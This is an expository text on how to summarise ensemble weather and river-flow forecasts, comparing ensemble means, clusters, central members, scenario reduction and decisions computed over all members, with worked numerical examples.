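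*RainFlow* (2026), a model that estimates rainfall from infrared satellite images, has a similar gap. Its individual members had a root-mean-square error of 1.98 mm per hour, compared with 1.48 for a smooth baseline trained to give one estimate. Each member puts rain cells in specific places, which are often wrong, so the members detected 60% of the observed rain. The baseline detected 88% by spreading rain widely, but it had more false alarms.

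### What averaging does to curves and maps

The mean curve of the river example is 38, 40, 34. It gives the correct expected daily flows and the correct expected total, 112. But it never rises above 40, although every member reaches at least 55, so it shows three uneventful days when a flood is certain. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that this smoothness is mathematically correct, because a curve connecting the daily means was never meant to be a possible future.

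The mean curve is still the best single curve if the user cares about squared error. Summed over the three days and averaged over the five possible outcomes, its squared error is 690, compared with 1,380 for a member picked at random. This is partly due to what meteorologists call the *double penalty*. If the forecast is member A and the outcome is member B, the forecast is penalized twice, for missing the flood on day 1 and for predicting one on day 2 that doesn't come. Its squared error is 2,600, compared with 780 for the mean curve, which doesn't place the flood on either day.

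Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much smoothing this rewards. Let the outcome have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the forecast have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ with the outcome. The expected squared error is

s² + 1 − 2sρ,

which is lowest when s = ρ. If the correlation is 0.6, the best forecast has only 60% of the real variability and an expected squared error of 0.64. A forecast with full variability and the same correlation scores 0.80. Small weather features are the hardest to predict, so a network trained on squared error flattens them most.

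GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model trained this way, had an effective resolution of 1,250 km, although its grid points are about 28 km apart. Subich and colleagues retrained it briefly with a loss that penalises amplitude errors separately from position errors, which improved the effective resolution to 160 km. The retrained model produces realistic storms, but by the formula above, they should increase its squared error when their positions are hard to predict.

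The drawback of averaging is clearest for heavy rain. *Radar Maxima* (Hess, 2025) describes thunderstorms over Germany on 27 June 2024 that the German weather service's 20-member ensemble had forecast four hours ahead. The ensemble mean peaked at 18.2 mm for the hour from noon UTC, while radar measured up to 92.3 mm. Most members had heavy rain, but in different places, so their mean was unrealistically modest everywhere. Taking the highest member at each grid point was also unrealistic, giving up to 131 mm and putting rain over wide areas that stayed dry.

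The same loss of variation appears in a machine-learned model's statistics over many years. McGibbon and colleagues measured how much of the real variation in rainfall their models kept at scales of about 220 to 400 km. The older model, trained on squared error, kept 36%. The new model, which produces random members, kept 86% of the variation in daily rain. A version of it with the older model's six-hour time step, which is the fairer comparison, kept 94%.

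ECMWF's *Medium Range Forecasting*, a guide for forecasters, recommends the ensemble mean for pressure and temperature beyond the first days, since it is more accurate than the control run and changes less from one day's forecast to the next. The guide warns that pressure gradients in the mean weaken with lead time, so a forecaster who infers the wind from them will underestimate it. Average cloud and average rain may also be inconsistent with each other. The guide advises using probabilities instead when the members are far apart.

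Some forecasters try to correct the mean map. *HRRRCast* (2025), a machine-learned model for the United States, uses a *probability-matched mean* for radar images. It ranks the grid points by their ensemble mean, then replaces the mean values with a sample of the members' own values, assigned in order from the highest at the top-ranked point to the lowest at the bottom. In the three-day river example, this gives 35, 60 and 25. The flood is back, but firmly on day 2, because the mean was 40 on that day and 38 on day 1, even though only two of the five members flood on day 2.

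### A mean where no member lies

Averaging does most harm when the members form separate groups. In *Solving the puzzle of tropical cyclone track bifurcation*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled forecasts from up to eight centres for 1,179 Northern Hemisphere storms between 2011 and 2025, and looked for ensembles whose tracks split into two branches. The smaller branch had to hold at least 20% of the members, and after five days the branches had to be at least 600 km apart, measured across the direction of travel. Sixty-one storms, about 5% of the total, met these criteria. In each, the mean position was at least 300 km from the centre of the smaller branch.

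In 2023, some ensemble members took Typhoon Khanun to China and others turned it sharply towards Japan. The average of these tracks lies in the East China Sea, so a forecaster who published only the average would not have warned either country properly.

### Clusters and their representative members

The usual alternative to one mean is to sort the members into groups, or *clusters*, and describe each. Ferranti and Corti (2011), in *New clustering products*, set out the method that ECMWF introduced in 2010:

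1. Take the 500-hectopascal height over Europe and the North Atlantic for all 51 members over a window of several days, such as days 5 to 7.
2. Compress these maps into a few numbers per member that keep at least 80% of the variance.
3. Split the members into two to six clusters so that members of a cluster are close together and the clusters are far apart.
4. Represent each cluster by the real member closest to its centre, and give it a probability equal to the cluster's share of the members.

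In the forecast of 2 February 2011, the clusters had 22, 15 and 14 members, which gives probabilities of 43%, 29% and 27%. Because these probabilities are estimated from 51 members, each has a standard error of 6 to 7 percentage points. By day 7, the first scenario had strong westerly winds across the Atlantic, the second had weakened westerlies, and the third had high pressure reaching the British Isles.

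Each representative member is a physically consistent forecast with realistic storms. ECMWF's *Clustering* describes averaging the members of each cluster as the other option. The average is smoother than a single member. It is less smooth than the mean of the whole ensemble because the members of a cluster resemble one another.

Ferranti and Corti used the CRPS to measure how much the reduction worsened forecasts from January to November 2010. They repeated each representative member as many times as its cluster had members. The representatives scored worse than the full ensemble, but significantly better than the same number of members picked at random. The ensemble mean scored about the same as the random picks, which is roughly what theory predicts. For a reliable, normally distributed forecast, the CRPS is 41% worse when only the mean is issued than when the full distribution is, 50%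 worse with two random members, and 33% worse with three.

Clusters on a chart are weaker evidence of distinct futures than they appear. ECMWF's clustering method compares each split of the ensemble with splits of synthetic ensembles that have no separate groups. In the 2011 version, a split can pass if it is clearer than 55% of the synthetic ones, so an ensemble with no real groups would pass about 45% of the time for any given number of clusters. According to ECMWF's *ENS cluster products*, the algorithm finds no significant clusters when the ensemble is homogeneous enough.

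The clusters also depend on the chosen variable and region. Two members with nearly the same flow at 5.5 km may have quite different rain in a given valley, so Ferranti and Corti advise users interested in surface conditions to compute their own clusters from surface variables.

### The most central member

A user who can take only one scenario can pick the member with the smallest average distance to the others. In the river example, D and E tie. D's average squared error over the five possible outcomes is 1,085, between the mean curve's 690 and the random member's 1,380. The most central member can never do worse than the random one on this measure, because the random member's error is an average over all the members. Unlike the mean curve, D contains a flood, but it puts the flood on day 2 without showing any uncertainty.

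*Single Member Selection in Ensemble Forecasting* argues for using a real member instead of the mean, based on a nine-member seasonal forecast of global rainfall. The mean varied less from place to place than any member did and didn't represent a likely state of the atmosphere, while the best member looked like a feasible rainfall map. However, the best member was identified by its correlation with what happened, which a forecaster can't know in advance.

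### Scenario reduction

In *stochastic optimisation*, a planner searches for the decision with the lowest average cost over a set of weighted scenarios. One example is *unit commitment*, in which a grid operator decides today which power plants to start and adjusts their output tomorrow. Each extra scenario makes the search slower, so planners reduce the set first. *Scenario Reduction for the Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problem* (2025) uses a method that Dupačová and colleagues published in 2003, called *forward selection*:

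1. Keep the most central scenario.
2. Add the scenario that most reduces the average distance from each original scenario to the nearest one kept.
3. Repeat until the set has the desired size.
4. Give the probability of each dropped scenario to the nearest one kept.

The average distance in step 2 is the *Kantorovich* or *Wasserstein distance* between the full set and the reduced one. It is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one set into the other. According to *A review on recent advances in scenario aggregation methods* (2022), planners minimise this distance because, if it is small enough, the best decision for the reduced set will be close to the best decision for the full set. Finding the best reduced set is very hard, so forward selection adds one scenario at a time. *Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs* (2026) reports that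 forward selection is certain to find the best set only when the planner keeps a single scenario.

The table applies the method to the river example, measuring the straight-line distance between trajectories and starting with D.

| Members kept, with weights | Average distance moved | Flood on some day | Flood on day 3 | Flow reaches 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five, 20% each | 0 | 100% | 20% | 60% |
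| D 40%, E 40%, C 20% | 3.5 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| D 60%, E 40% | 12.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| D 100% | 27.0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Three members are enough to preserve the daily chances of a flood. But D and E are milder than A and B, which they replace, so the chance of a flow of 60 falls from 60% to 20%. Central members tend to be moderate. With two members, C is also dropped and its probability goes to D, so a flood on day 3 becomes a flood on day 2.

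Forward selection keeps a rare member only if it is very far from the rest. Suppose one member forecasts a storm and is at a distance of 100 from the nearest member already kept. Adding it reduces the total distance by 100. If another candidate would bring ten ordinary members closer by 12 each, it reduces the total by 120 and is chosen first. Clustering also tends to drop rare members, since a lone extreme member usually joins the nearest large cluster, which a milder member then represents.

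The reduced set also depends on the choice of distance. A change in flow from 5 to 25 is ten times as large as one from 49 to 51, but only the second floods the town. A planner can choose a distance that reflects costs rather than flow alone, though the reduced set will then suit that one decision.

Some planners accept scenarios that aren't ensemble members. *Scenario Reduction Revisited* (2017) distinguishes methods that keep original scenarios from methods that can place new ones anywhere. When a method of the second kind chooses a single scenario to minimize squared distance, the best choice is the mean curve, which again smooths out the variation in individual members.

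Reducing an ensemble cannot recover a possible outcome that its members missed. Until 29 July 2023, every member of ECMWF's ensemble forecast that Typhoon Khanun would reach China. The branch towards Japan, which the storm followed, appeared on 30 July. Zou and colleagues found signs of that branch three days earlier in the winds of ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, by computing where storms that start close together end up far apart. They propose starting some ensemble members on each side of such boundaries. Those members would no longer be random draws, so forecasters would have to weight them before treating the share of members in each branch as a probability.

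### Taking a decision over all the members

Suppose a town can protect itself for all three days at a cost of C, and otherwise loses L if the flow reaches 50 on any day. The flow reaches 50 in every member of the river ensemble, so a town that uses the members protects itself whenever C is less than L. The mean curve peaks at 40, so a town that uses only the mean curve never protects itself, however low C is. A town that has only the daily probabilities and acts on the highest, 40%, protects itself only when C is less than 0.4L.

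The general method is to compute the cost of each possible action in each member, average over the members, and choose the action with the lowest average:

average cost of action a = Σ wₖ × (cost of a if member k happens),

where wₖ is the weight of member k. Gneiting uses the standard name for the choice this gives, the *Bayes act*. The single-number forecasts in the first table are a special case in which the action is to issue a number.

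Suppose each day of protection costs the town 30 and an unprotected flood costs it 100. The town can protect on any combination of days. The table shows which days it would choose if it relied on each summary.

| Forecast used | Days protected | Cost the user expects | Average cost over the five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five members | 1 and 2 | 80 | 80 |
| D 40%, E 40%, C 20% | 1 and 2 | 80 | 80 |
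| D 60%, E 40% | 1 and 2 | 60 | 80 |
| D alone | 2 | 30 | 90 |
| Mean curve | None | 0 | 100 |

Using two representative members leads to the right choice here but understates its cost, because neither includes the flood on day 3. If the ensemble is reliable, the last column shows what the town would pay on average.

As with peaks and totals, the calculation is done for each member before averaging. A flood model run on the average rain might produce no flood at all. On the day of the German thunderstorms, no more than 65% of members had over 10 mm of rain at any one grid point. Checking each member for that much rain anywhere in a 22 km box gave stronger signals, but also high probabilities in many places that stayed dry. Hess therefore recalibrates such probabilities against past radar measurements.

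A summary is enough when the expected loss of every action depends on the members only through that summary. If a hydropower company earns a fixed price for each unit of water, its expected income over the three days depends only on the mean total, 112. If the loss is the squared error, the best action also depends only on the mean, although its expected loss depends on the variance. The reservoir operator needs one quantile, and the town that buys protection for all three days needs the probability of a flood on any of them, so the forecaster has to know what the user is deciding to compute the right summary.

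A summary is also enough when the members agree. *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF* (Buizza and Richardson, 2017) shows a July 2017 forecast grouped into clusters of 31, 11 and 9 members. All three clusters had almost the same flow over southeastern Europe, and the spread of the wind forecast for Istanbul four days ahead was small, so a forecaster there could have used the representative member of any cluster.
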